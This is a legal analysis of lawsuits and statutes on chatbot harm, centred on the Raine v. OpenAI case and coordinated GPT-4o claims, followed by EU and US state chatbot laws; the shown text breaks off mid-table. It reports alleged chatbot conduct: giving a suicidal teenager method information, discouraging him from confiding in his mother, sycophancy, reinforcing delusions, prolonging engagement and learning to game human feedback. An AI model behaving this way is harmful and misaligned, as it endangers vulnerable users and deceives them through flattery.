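Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls this the first wrongful death suit against the company. By December 2026, 33 private cases were before one judge in San Francisco, and nine states had also sued. None of these cases appears to have reached a jury, so most of what the plaintiffs say about OpenAI's knowledge is still allegation.

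### The coordinated cases

In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven other lawsuits asked California's courts to handle their cases together with the Raines'. Four of the suits were over a death, and three were over harm to the plaintiffs themselves. The plaintiffs said all eight cases involved the same version of ChatGPT and the same features, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, and a tendency to prolong conversations.

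Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the cases on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). By then there were 12 cases, which became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. OpenAI had supported coordination and the Raines had opposed it. Murphy paused every case until a permanent judge took over. The Raines had filed first, so they probably had the most to lose from a delay.

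The proceeding is now before Judge Ethan Schulman. At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Swift expected the litigation to last for years. As of early December, Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the claims are legally sufficient.

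Coordinating the lawsuits makes it cheaper to prove what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o in general, because every plaintiff can use the same internal documents and depositions. It helps much less with proving what the company knew about a particular user, which each family still has to show from its own relative's conversations and account records.

### What the Raines say OpenAI knew

According to *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, Adam first asked ChatGPT about geometry and chemistry, then began talking to it about loneliness and later suicide. He told it about several attempts. It often suggested that he get help, but it also allegedly gave him information about methods, advised him not to confide in his mother and offered to help him write a note. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side he chose to show, while ChatGPT had "seen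 it all".

His parents made seven claims, which require different kinds of knowledge.

| Claim | Knowledge the law requires | Knowledge the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | None | Altman knew that safety testing was insufficient |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | The risk was known or knowable | Safety staff's warnings, moderation tools, industry research and records of harm to users revealed severe risks |
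| Negligent design | What a reasonable company would have foreseen | Vulnerable users would foreseeably become dependent and turn to ChatGPT in a crisis |
| Negligent failure to warn | What a reasonable company would have known | OpenAI actually knew, and Altman had said teenagers used ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" |
| Unfair competition | Usually none, though the alleged breach of California's law against encouraging suicide requires a deliberate act | OpenAI promoted safety features that it knew "routinely failed" |
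| Wrongful death (the parents' own losses) | Depends on the claim behind it | As above |
| Survival action (claims Adam could have brought) | Depends on the claim behind it; punitive damages require at least conscious disregard | OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of vulnerable minors |

Some of this alleged knowledge concerns a danger other than user dependence. The Raines say Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. But some of the staff they cite worked on catastrophic risks from AI, not on risks to distressed teenagers. Their criticisms suggest that OpenAI knew it was hurrying, which helps a negligence claim, but don't show that it knew users might become dependent.

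The test results are more relevant. OpenAI had apparently tested GPT-4o's safety mostly with single questions, and in those tests the model scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. If the Raines are right about the earlier tests, they left out the kind of long conversations that brought Adam to harm. OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, four months after his death, so the score is better evidence of what the company could have learned than of what it knew.

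In their complaint, the Raines also object to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT's behavior. The rules allegedly required the model to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify their intent. By contrast, ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text outright. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have ended conversations about suicide in the same way.

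The copyright comparison shows that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse requests, but not that ending the conversation would have been safer. Refusing to provide song lyrics does little harm, but a chatbot that suddenly stops replying to a suicidal person may leave them alone in a crisis. The Raines have a stronger argument about information on suicide methods, which ChatGPT could have withheld while continuing to talk to Adam and urging him to call someone.

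The Raines' evidence on engagement is thinner. They allege that by March 2025 Adam was spending almost four hours a day with ChatGPT, and that it kept inviting him to say more. They infer that OpenAI put session length ahead of safety. But a chatbot might invite a distressed person to keep talking because its maker trained it to be supportive. To connect the invitations with a commercial decision, the Raines will need documents about how and why OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

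### From recklessness to intent

The Raines later amended their complaint, reportedly changing their theory from recklessness to intentional misconduct. They alleged that OpenAI had deliberately loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm before Adam died. Intent is harder to prove, and several of their claims can succeed without it, so the change seems odd at first.

One reason is punitive damages. A company accused of conscious disregard can answer that it misjudged or overlooked the danger, but it can't say it overlooked a rule it decided to change. If a senior executive approved the change, the Raines would also have much of the proof they need that the decision came from someone whose conduct the law attributes to OpenAI.

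Proving intent could also help plaintiffs establish causation. In negligence cases, courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the death. But in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable for the victim's suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it.

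The allegation may also weaken arguments that other people were to blame. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that defendants who commit intentional torts cannot use other people's negligence to reduce their share of damages for losses such as pain and grief. That rule could matter a great deal, because OpenAI has pointed to Adam's conduct and to the people he turned to for help. But it applies only if the Raines prove an intentional tort, and deliberately changing a policy isn't necessarily one.

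The main weakness of the new theory is that OpenAI may have intended to change a rule without intending to distress or injure anyone. It could say that flat refusals drive suicidal people away, and that it wanted ChatGPT to keep talking to them and direct them to help. If internal messages support that account, the change looks like a safety judgment that may have been wrong. It looks like exploitation if the messages show that staff predicted more deaths and managers chose longer conversations anyway.

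The Raines risk little by alleging intent, because plaintiffs can argue intent and negligence in the same case and win on negligence alone. They may lose some credibility if they can't support the allegation. Proving intent could also make damages harder to collect from a small company, since California doesn't let insurers cover willful wrongs, but that is less of a concern with OpenAI.

### OpenAI's defenses

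OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If Schulman agrees, both strict liability claims fail. The judges in the Character.AI case and in Kaley's disagreed on whether similar software is a product, and neither ruling binds him. The negligence claims don't depend on that question, as Kaley's verdict showed.

The company also denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the complaint, it said he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes the company's statement that Adam said he had repeatedly reached out to people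 he trusted.

Adam Raine's history of suicidal thoughts is serious evidence for OpenAI. The Raines' own complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But the legal test for causation is only whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, and a chatbot can make an existing illness worse. The history also weakens OpenAI's position on what it should have done, because Adam had told ChatGPT about it.

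The 100 referrals can support either side too. They make it harder to say that OpenAI ignored suicidal users, since it had evidently trained ChatGPT to refer them to help. But a model that repeats the same advice 100 times while the user gets worse is not helping much, and each referral suggests that the software had detected a sign of danger. The referrals also don't rebut the claim that OpenAI failed to warn Adam's parents, who say they knew nothing of these conversations.

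OpenAI's argument based on its terms of use is weaker. TechSpot reports that the company blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT and said its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

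Edelson's argument is stronger. OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should handle such conversations, so it can hardly call them unforeseeable. People in a suicidal crisis are also unlikely to follow terms of use, and in California a minor can usually cancel a contract. The terms might be a stronger defense against an adult who disguised the purpose of a question. Adam allegedly did this at least once by saying he was creating a character, but according to the complaint, ChatGPT had already suggested fiction as a possible reason for asking.

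### Knowing a danger and knowing a user

A company that knows its chatbot endangers some users may be required to warn everyone or change the design, even if it doesn't know who those users are. If the company knew that a particular user was in crisis, there is also the question of whether it should have stopped the harmful replies, had a person read the conversation, or alerted a parent or the police.

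A federal judge observed in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* that even general knowledge has to be about the relevant danger. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. A bank representing Adams's estate sued in California state court, and its case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued separately in federal court.

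OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because the state case was so similar. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. One reason he gave was that "failure to warn depends on defendants' knowledge, actual or constructive, of the risk", as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Constructive knowledge is what a company should have known. OpenAI might have known, or had reason to know, that GPT-4o could lead a deluded user to harm himself but not that it could lead him to attack someone else, or the reverse.

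The order didn't decide whether OpenAI knew of either risk. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Lyons, accurately describes it as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but that could suggest Seeborg had assessed the claims themselves. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he was applying a doctrine about when federal courts should defer to state courts. The case has since moved to Judge William Orrick.

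Seeborg's remark could still cause trouble for many plaintiffs, because the coordinated cases involve suicide, delusion, dependence and violence, and evidence that OpenAI knew of one of these doesn't automatically prove that it knew of the others. The newest cases add to this range. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. "Eudaimonia" and "flourishing", terms from Greek ethics, came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. A warning about emotional dependence might not have prepared a parent for such conversations.

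But a court could define the risk more broadly. If OpenAI knew that GPT-4o tended to agree with whatever a disturbed user believed, it didn't need to predict the particular belief. How much the differences between the cases matter will depend largely on how broadly Schulman and Orrick define the risk.

### Whether an automated flag counts as knowledge

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also allegedly recorded that he was 16.

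It isn't clear how the lawyers obtained the scores, since they filed the complaint before OpenAI would ordinarily have had to hand over internal records. They may have run Adam's messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. That would show what the company could have detected, but not that it detected anything at the time. The system also made at least one serious mistake. According to the complaint, it gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last image Adam uploaded.

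Even a genuine flag doesn't give a company knowledge in the ordinary sense if nobody reads it. The judge in the Character.AI case similarly distinguished a bank that disregards suspicious activity from one whose own investigator has examined the account. By that reasoning, the flags in Adam's case are good evidence that OpenAI should have known he was in danger, but weak evidence that anyone there knew.

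A company of OpenAI's size could hire enough people to review every flag, though OpenAI could argue otherwise. By its later estimate, about 1.2 million users a week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each user would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. OpenAI could start with minors and with users whose flags were increasing. However, strangers would be reading very private conversations, which many users would reasonably resent.

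In a stalking case, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a user's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". A safety employee allegedly reviewed the account the next day, decided the suspension was a mistake and restored it, although the chats named people the user was targeting. The woman he was allegedly stalking later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge has ordered the account to stay blocked.

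If those facts are true, OpenAI can't say that only a machine had seen the chats. Its best defense is that the employee made an honest mistake, but that defense became much weaker once the woman wrote to the company herself.

The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 raise the same issue on a larger scale. The families say OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent in not telling the police (Michigan Public, 2026). Edelson PC, which represents plaintiffs, says the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. The firm also says that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police and that Altman apologized publicly. Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September, accusing OpenAI's executives of putting its image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits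 claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

OpenAI makes the opposite argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It says it could not have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn in a way that would have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense is persuasive where a user asked scattered questions and nothing was flagged, but much less so where the company had already flagged the account for planning violence.

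OpenAI may have had no legal duty to act even if it clearly knew of a user's plans, because people generally have no duty to control what others do. California makes an exception for therapists, who since a 1976 ruling have had to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Plaintiffs want courts to extend that reasoning to chatbots that users confide in. OpenAI can answer that a therapist knows a few dozen patients and is trained to judge threats, while its staff would have to judge threats by strangers from text alone.

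### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they weren't, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

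The eight states say OpenAI kept up a façade of safety. They point to its largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency. Other allegations have little to do with engagement, such as bad tax advice, the collection of children's data and computer crimes by AI agents.

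A state that sues OpenAI for deception avoids several of the difficulties the Raines face. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death or that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI also can't easily rely on the First Amendment, because the claim is about the company's own statements rather than the chatbot's replies.

The states will have difficulty finding statements that were specific, important to users and false. A court may treat "trustworthy and reliable" as ordinary sales talk. The pledge of computing power was specific, but few parents would have chosen a chatbot because of it. The age ratings are more promising, because parents rely on such ratings and a state can compare them with OpenAI's test results for conversations with minors. OpenAI will point out that it has openly admitted faults in its models, including sycophancy. Those admissions help it only from the dates it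 made them, and only if they were prominent enough for parents to see.

What OpenAI knew becomes important when a state asks for penalties. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its deceptive practices act, and counts a violation as willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. An internal test that contradicted a public assurance would be strong evidence of willfulness. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance and wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". The claim against Altman will probably require evidence of what he himself knew and decided, not just what his staff knew.

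### Which claims look strongest

Negligence looks like the strongest private claim, particularly on behalf of a minor who discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. The plaintiff doesn't have to persuade a court that ChatGPT is a product or a jury that anyone at OpenAI meant harm. OpenAI foresaw that suicidal people would use ChatGPT, because it wrote rules for those conversations. The plaintiff can then argue that a reasonable company would have tested long conversations before selling a chatbot built for them. Causation is the weak point, as in nearly all of these cases.

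Strict liability for a defective design would be easier to prove, but the claim is more likely to be dismissed because it is disputed whether a chatbot is a product. The claim of intentional misconduct is the weakest on the public evidence, because it depends on why OpenAI changed its rules. In the cases about flagged accounts, the plaintiffs have better evidence of what OpenAI knew but a less certain argument that it had to act.

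The states may be able to win a judgment more easily than any family, if they can match a specific promise with an internal finding that contradicted it. But such a judgment might reveal little about engagement optimization, because a company can lie about safety without having trained its chatbot to keep people talking.

The dates of the deaths also affect how well each plaintiff can show that OpenAI knew of the danger. Adam died 18 days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged that sycophantic conversations could cause distress, so his parents must rely on earlier warnings. Lyons has better evidence, because Soelberg died more than three months after that acknowledgment and one day after OpenAI said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize delusion. But her own lawyers say Soelberg's mental health had been declining since 2018, and OpenAI will argue that his delusions would have led to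 the same outcome without ChatGPT.

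## Statutes that set their own standard in Europe and the American states

The families suing OpenAI have to rely on legal rules that courts mostly developed for physical products. The European Union and a dozen American states now have statutes that apply directly to chatbots. Under some of them, a company can break the law without knowing its chatbot is dangerous. Under several others, liability depends on whether the company knew the user was a child.

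### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of AI practices since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two of the bans could cover engagement optimization, and a regulator has to prove every element of the one it uses.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
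|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Marketing, putting into service or using an AI system | The same |
| Method | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Influence | The "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior, by appreciably impairing an informed decision | The same "objective, or the effect", with no need to show an impaired decision |
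| Harm | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these elements. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

Children count as vulnerable because of their age, and adults with a long-term mental illness may count because of a disability. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it, so the only ban that mentions exploitation doesn't cover many users of companion apps. A regulator acting for a lonely adult would have to use the manipulation ban instead.

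A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says regulators should read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Anyone can complain to a national regulator, but an injured user has to seek compensation under other laws.

### Why "effect" matters

A chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn to manipulate some users, as happened in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. In the European Commission's view, the word "purposefully" in the ban does not give the company a defense, even if nobody there wanted this. It reads the ban as covering systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", and one of its examples is a model that learns to game human feedback.

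The Commission, however, exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. It also considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, judged by objective criteria such as the state of the science. This is closer to California's known-or-knowable standard than to strict liability, so a company that never looked for harm has little defense.

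One of the Commission's examples is a wellness chatbot that pushes users to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water. Even though the company wanted to make people healthier, the chatbot is illegal if the company took no adequate precautions and could reasonably have expected some users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm such as a heart attack.

What a company knows about its system can still matter. The Commission says that a system with an accidental bias against poor people does not automatically exploit them, but that a company does exploit them if it knows the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot company that discovers its product is making teenagers dependent and leaves it unchanged.

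In its guidelines, the Commission gives an example of harmful manipulation in which a companion app uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users dependent, which could lead to suicidal behavior. It also warns about chatbots that simulate emotions with children in a way that "manipulates engagement time". It describes a lawful companion app that is humanlike, responds to emotions and increases engagement, but isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The lawful app could have almost the same features as the harmful one, so a case would depend mainly on evidence of likely harm.

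A company could defend itself by citing the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warmer chatbot did not measurably change average well-being. The Commission normally asks how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but it allows regulators to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalized. It also says regulators can act before addiction-like behavior develops if such behavior is reasonably likely.

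### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation, and member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that it covers products marketed after December 8, a date the EU has corrected from December 9 in the original text. Someone harmed by GPT-4o in 2025 therefore can't use the new rules, but they will cover new chatbots marketed from December 9 onward.

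In the EU, manufacturers are liable for defective products regardless of fault, and AI and other software now count as products (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*; their firm's blog, Inside Privacy). OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much weaker there.

A company could still argue that the harm came from information and not from the software. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the model, which keeps generating such advice. Judge Conway faced much the same dispute in the Character.AI case.

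Claimants can recover for medically recognized psychological injury. That should include psychosis or diagnosed depression, but probably not a feeling of dependence that no doctor would treat as an illness.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This resembles California's known-or-knowable standard, except that the company has the burden of proof instead of the injured person. The directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Chatbot companies control their models long after release, so a study published a year later could defeat this defense.

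Member states may depart from this defense. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany is keeping it for most products. A company could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for a defect that nobody could have found.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts in many European countries have traditionally given claimants little access to a company's files. Under the new rules, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, and the court can require the company to make that evidence understandable. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

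A court can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that companies can rebut these presumptions. The presumption of causation could help families like the Raines, though they would still have to show that the chatbot probably contributed to the death.

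Reed Smith warns companies that many EU countries don't treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. The kind of advice Meta fought to keep secret in Washington could be easier to obtain in those countries.

By August 2026, only three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had adopted the directive. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had shown no public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were expected to finish in the fall, so the number may be higher now. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured user generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and must rely on existing national law.

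### California's SB 243

California was one of the first states to regulate companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. General assistants like ChatGPT probably qualify, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company markets it.

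If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it isn't one. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These duties cover users of all ages, regardless of what the operator knows about them.

Other duties apply only when the operator "knows" a user "is a minor". It must then disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. An operator could avoid these duties by not finding out how old its users are. The required reminders are also infrequent. Adam Raine allegedly spent almost four hours a day with ChatGPT, so the duty would have required at most one reminder a day, and perhaps none if he split his use into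 several sessions.

From July 2027, operators must report every year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish data from the reports. The number could help plaintiffs show that a company knew how many suicidal people were using its product, though it doesn't measure whether the referrals helped.

SB 243 also lets an injured person sue for an injunction, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The plaintiff has to prove that a violation caused the injury, but not that the company knew of the danger. A missed break reminder is easier to prove than a defective design, though it may be hard to show that the reminder would have prevented the injury.

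SB 243 contains little about engagement optimization. An earlier version, which CalMatters reproduces, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The legislature removed those provisions before passing the bill.

### Adam's Law

California addressed the subject again in 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

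The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, removes the weakness in the word "knows" by requiring operators either to determine users' ages or to apply the main child protections to everyone. Most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027. Default settings will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and will turn off push notifications and memory between conversations. Operators may enable memory for users aged 16 and over if they add safeguards. Only a parent can change the defaults.

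Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
- claiming to be conscious or expressing romantic interest; and
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

The law explicitly restricts several behaviors that researchers have found in companion apps. Prosecutors can enforce it in civil court, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue.

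Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, record its test results and reasonably mitigate any risk it finds. A company like the unaware one described at the start would therefore break the law by not assessing those risks. The law also requires independent audits, and the operator must keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years, which preserves evidence for both sides.

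The law covers "severe and reasonably foreseeable" psychological harm "to a reasonable child". In April, CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), a letter from business groups, raised concerns about the definition of harm. The bill then covered "severe or reasonably foreseeable" harm, which could have included mild harm that was foreseeable and severe harm that wasn't. The final wording is fairer to companies, but the "reasonable child" standard could be a problem for plaintiffs, because companies may argue that an unusually fragile child suffered psychological harm that a reasonable child would not have. That standard does not apply to physical harm, including suicide.

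If an operator determines that a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law lets it connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead of alerting the parents. This is less strict than Lecher's account, which says operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

### New York and the other states

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to remind users regularly that the chatbot isn't human and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law applies whatever the company knows about the user's age.

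On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bans 12 categories of unsafe features and requires companies to check users' ages. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists "flattery or sycophancy" and emotional appeals among the banned outputs. AlgeriaTech reports that the law also bans engagement features that override safety guardrails, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

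An earlier version from the New York State Senate covered users only if the operator had "actual knowledge" that they were minors. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that this conflicted with the bill's requirement that companies check everyone's age. The objection was sound as a matter of drafting. In practice, a company that has to check ages can't rely on not knowing them.

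Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Nine of these laws take effect in 2027. Most require reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors, such as points or rewards, and against emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking adults for help.

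Connecticut instead forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Newsom had vetoed a similar California bill in 2025 because he thought it might ban chatbots for minors altogether. A determined user can get a language model to produce almost anything, so a court that read Connecticut's law literally could find that it imposes such a ban.

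| Law | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "objective, or the effect" | Distortion of the user's behavior |
| Product Liability Directive | What scientific and technical knowledge could discover | The defect |
| SB 243, duties to minors | "knows is a minor" | The user's age |
| Most state companion laws, as Tobey and colleagues summarize them | "knows, or has reason to know" | The user's age |
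| Connecticut | "reasonably foreseeable" | What the chatbot can do |
| Adam's Law | "reasonably foreseeable" | Physical, financial or psychological harm to a child |

Under rules like these, plaintiffs and regulators can avoid much of the argument over internal memos, but the rules are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A ban on flattery or emotional appeals singles out particular kinds of speech, unlike a time limit, which applies whatever the chatbot says. New York would probably have to explain why a milder rule, such as a warning, wouldn't protect children well enough.

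### Federal bills and attempts to override state laws

Congress has considered both adding federal rules and blocking state ones. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced a month earlier, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Neither bill appears to have become law as of early December 2026.

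In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a bill overriding many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override.

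Trump's order said the proposed bill should not override state child-safety laws. If the bill includes that exception, Adam's Law and New York's new law would probably survive. The rules most at risk would be those that also protect adults, such as SB 243's suicide protocol.

### A flattering chatbot under three laws

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot learns from users' ratings to flatter people, as GPT-4o did, without anyone at the company intending it. It tells a 15-year-old that a mediocre school essay is brilliant. It also spends months assuring a 40-year-old that he has uncovered a conspiracy, until he stops taking his medication. Assume the AI Act, Adam's Law and New York's new law are in force and cover the chatbot.

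Undeserved praise for a student's essay would not violate the AI Act, because it isn't significant harm. The praise may be disproportionate under Adam's Law, but the company complies if it took reasonable measures to prevent it. A company could probably defend an occasional lapse if it had trained and tested the chatbot to avoid sycophancy, but it would have difficulty if it had released the chatbot without testing for it. New York's ban, as Fox Rothschild describes it, isn't limited to excessive flattery, so the same praise could be illegal there even if it did no harm.

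The results are reversed for the 40-year-old. Neither state law would help him, because the relevant protections are for minors. The AI Act could apply if a regulator showed that the chatbot's flattery had seriously impaired his decision about the medication and was reasonably likely to lead to significant harm. The company would call the manipulation incidental, but that defense requires it to have taken appropriate precautions. If he had a long-term psychotic illness, the regulator could also invoke the ban on exploiting a disability.

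If safety staff had warned the company about the flattery before release, the warning would make little difference to the essay case in New York, which bans the flattery itself. In California, it would be strong evidence that the company's measures were not reasonable. In the 40-year-old's case, it would make the company's defense under the AI Act much harder, because the company could no longer say that it had not foreseen the harm.

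## Whether liability encourages or discourages safety research

A safety study can show a chatbot company that a feature is making some users ill while there is still time to change it, but the same study can later help prove to a jury that the company knew. People at both Philip Morris and Meta had noticed how such research might look to outsiders when Philip Morris closed Victor DeNoble's laboratory and Meta halted Project Mercury, though neither company's motive was certain. If companies are held liable only for the dangers they find, they have a reason not to look, and liability may leave users less safe.

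### A worked example

Suppose a company has a new feature that makes its chatbot more affectionate. The feature has a 20% chance of causing $100 million of harm and is otherwise harmless. A $2 million study would determine whether it is harmful. If it is, fixing it would cost $15 million, including income lost because people use the chatbot less.

Assume the company weighs each cost by its probability. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of a person who treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 as a certain payment of $10,000. On average, studying the feature and fixing it if necessary costs:

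$2 million + (20% × $15 million) = $5 million

Skipping the study leads to $20 million of harm on average, so the study is worth doing for society. But the company will do the study only if it would otherwise have to pay for enough of that harm.

If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, ignorance costs it nothing and the $5 million study is a waste of money. Under the known-or-knowable standard, plaintiffs can also win by proving that the danger was knowable. If they have a probability *q* of proving this, ignorance costs the company up to 20*q* million dollars, and the study pays for itself once *q* is greater than 0.25.

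| What the company does | Average cost if only actual knowledge counts | Average cost under the known-or-knowable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Never studies the feature | $0 | Up to $20 million × *q* |
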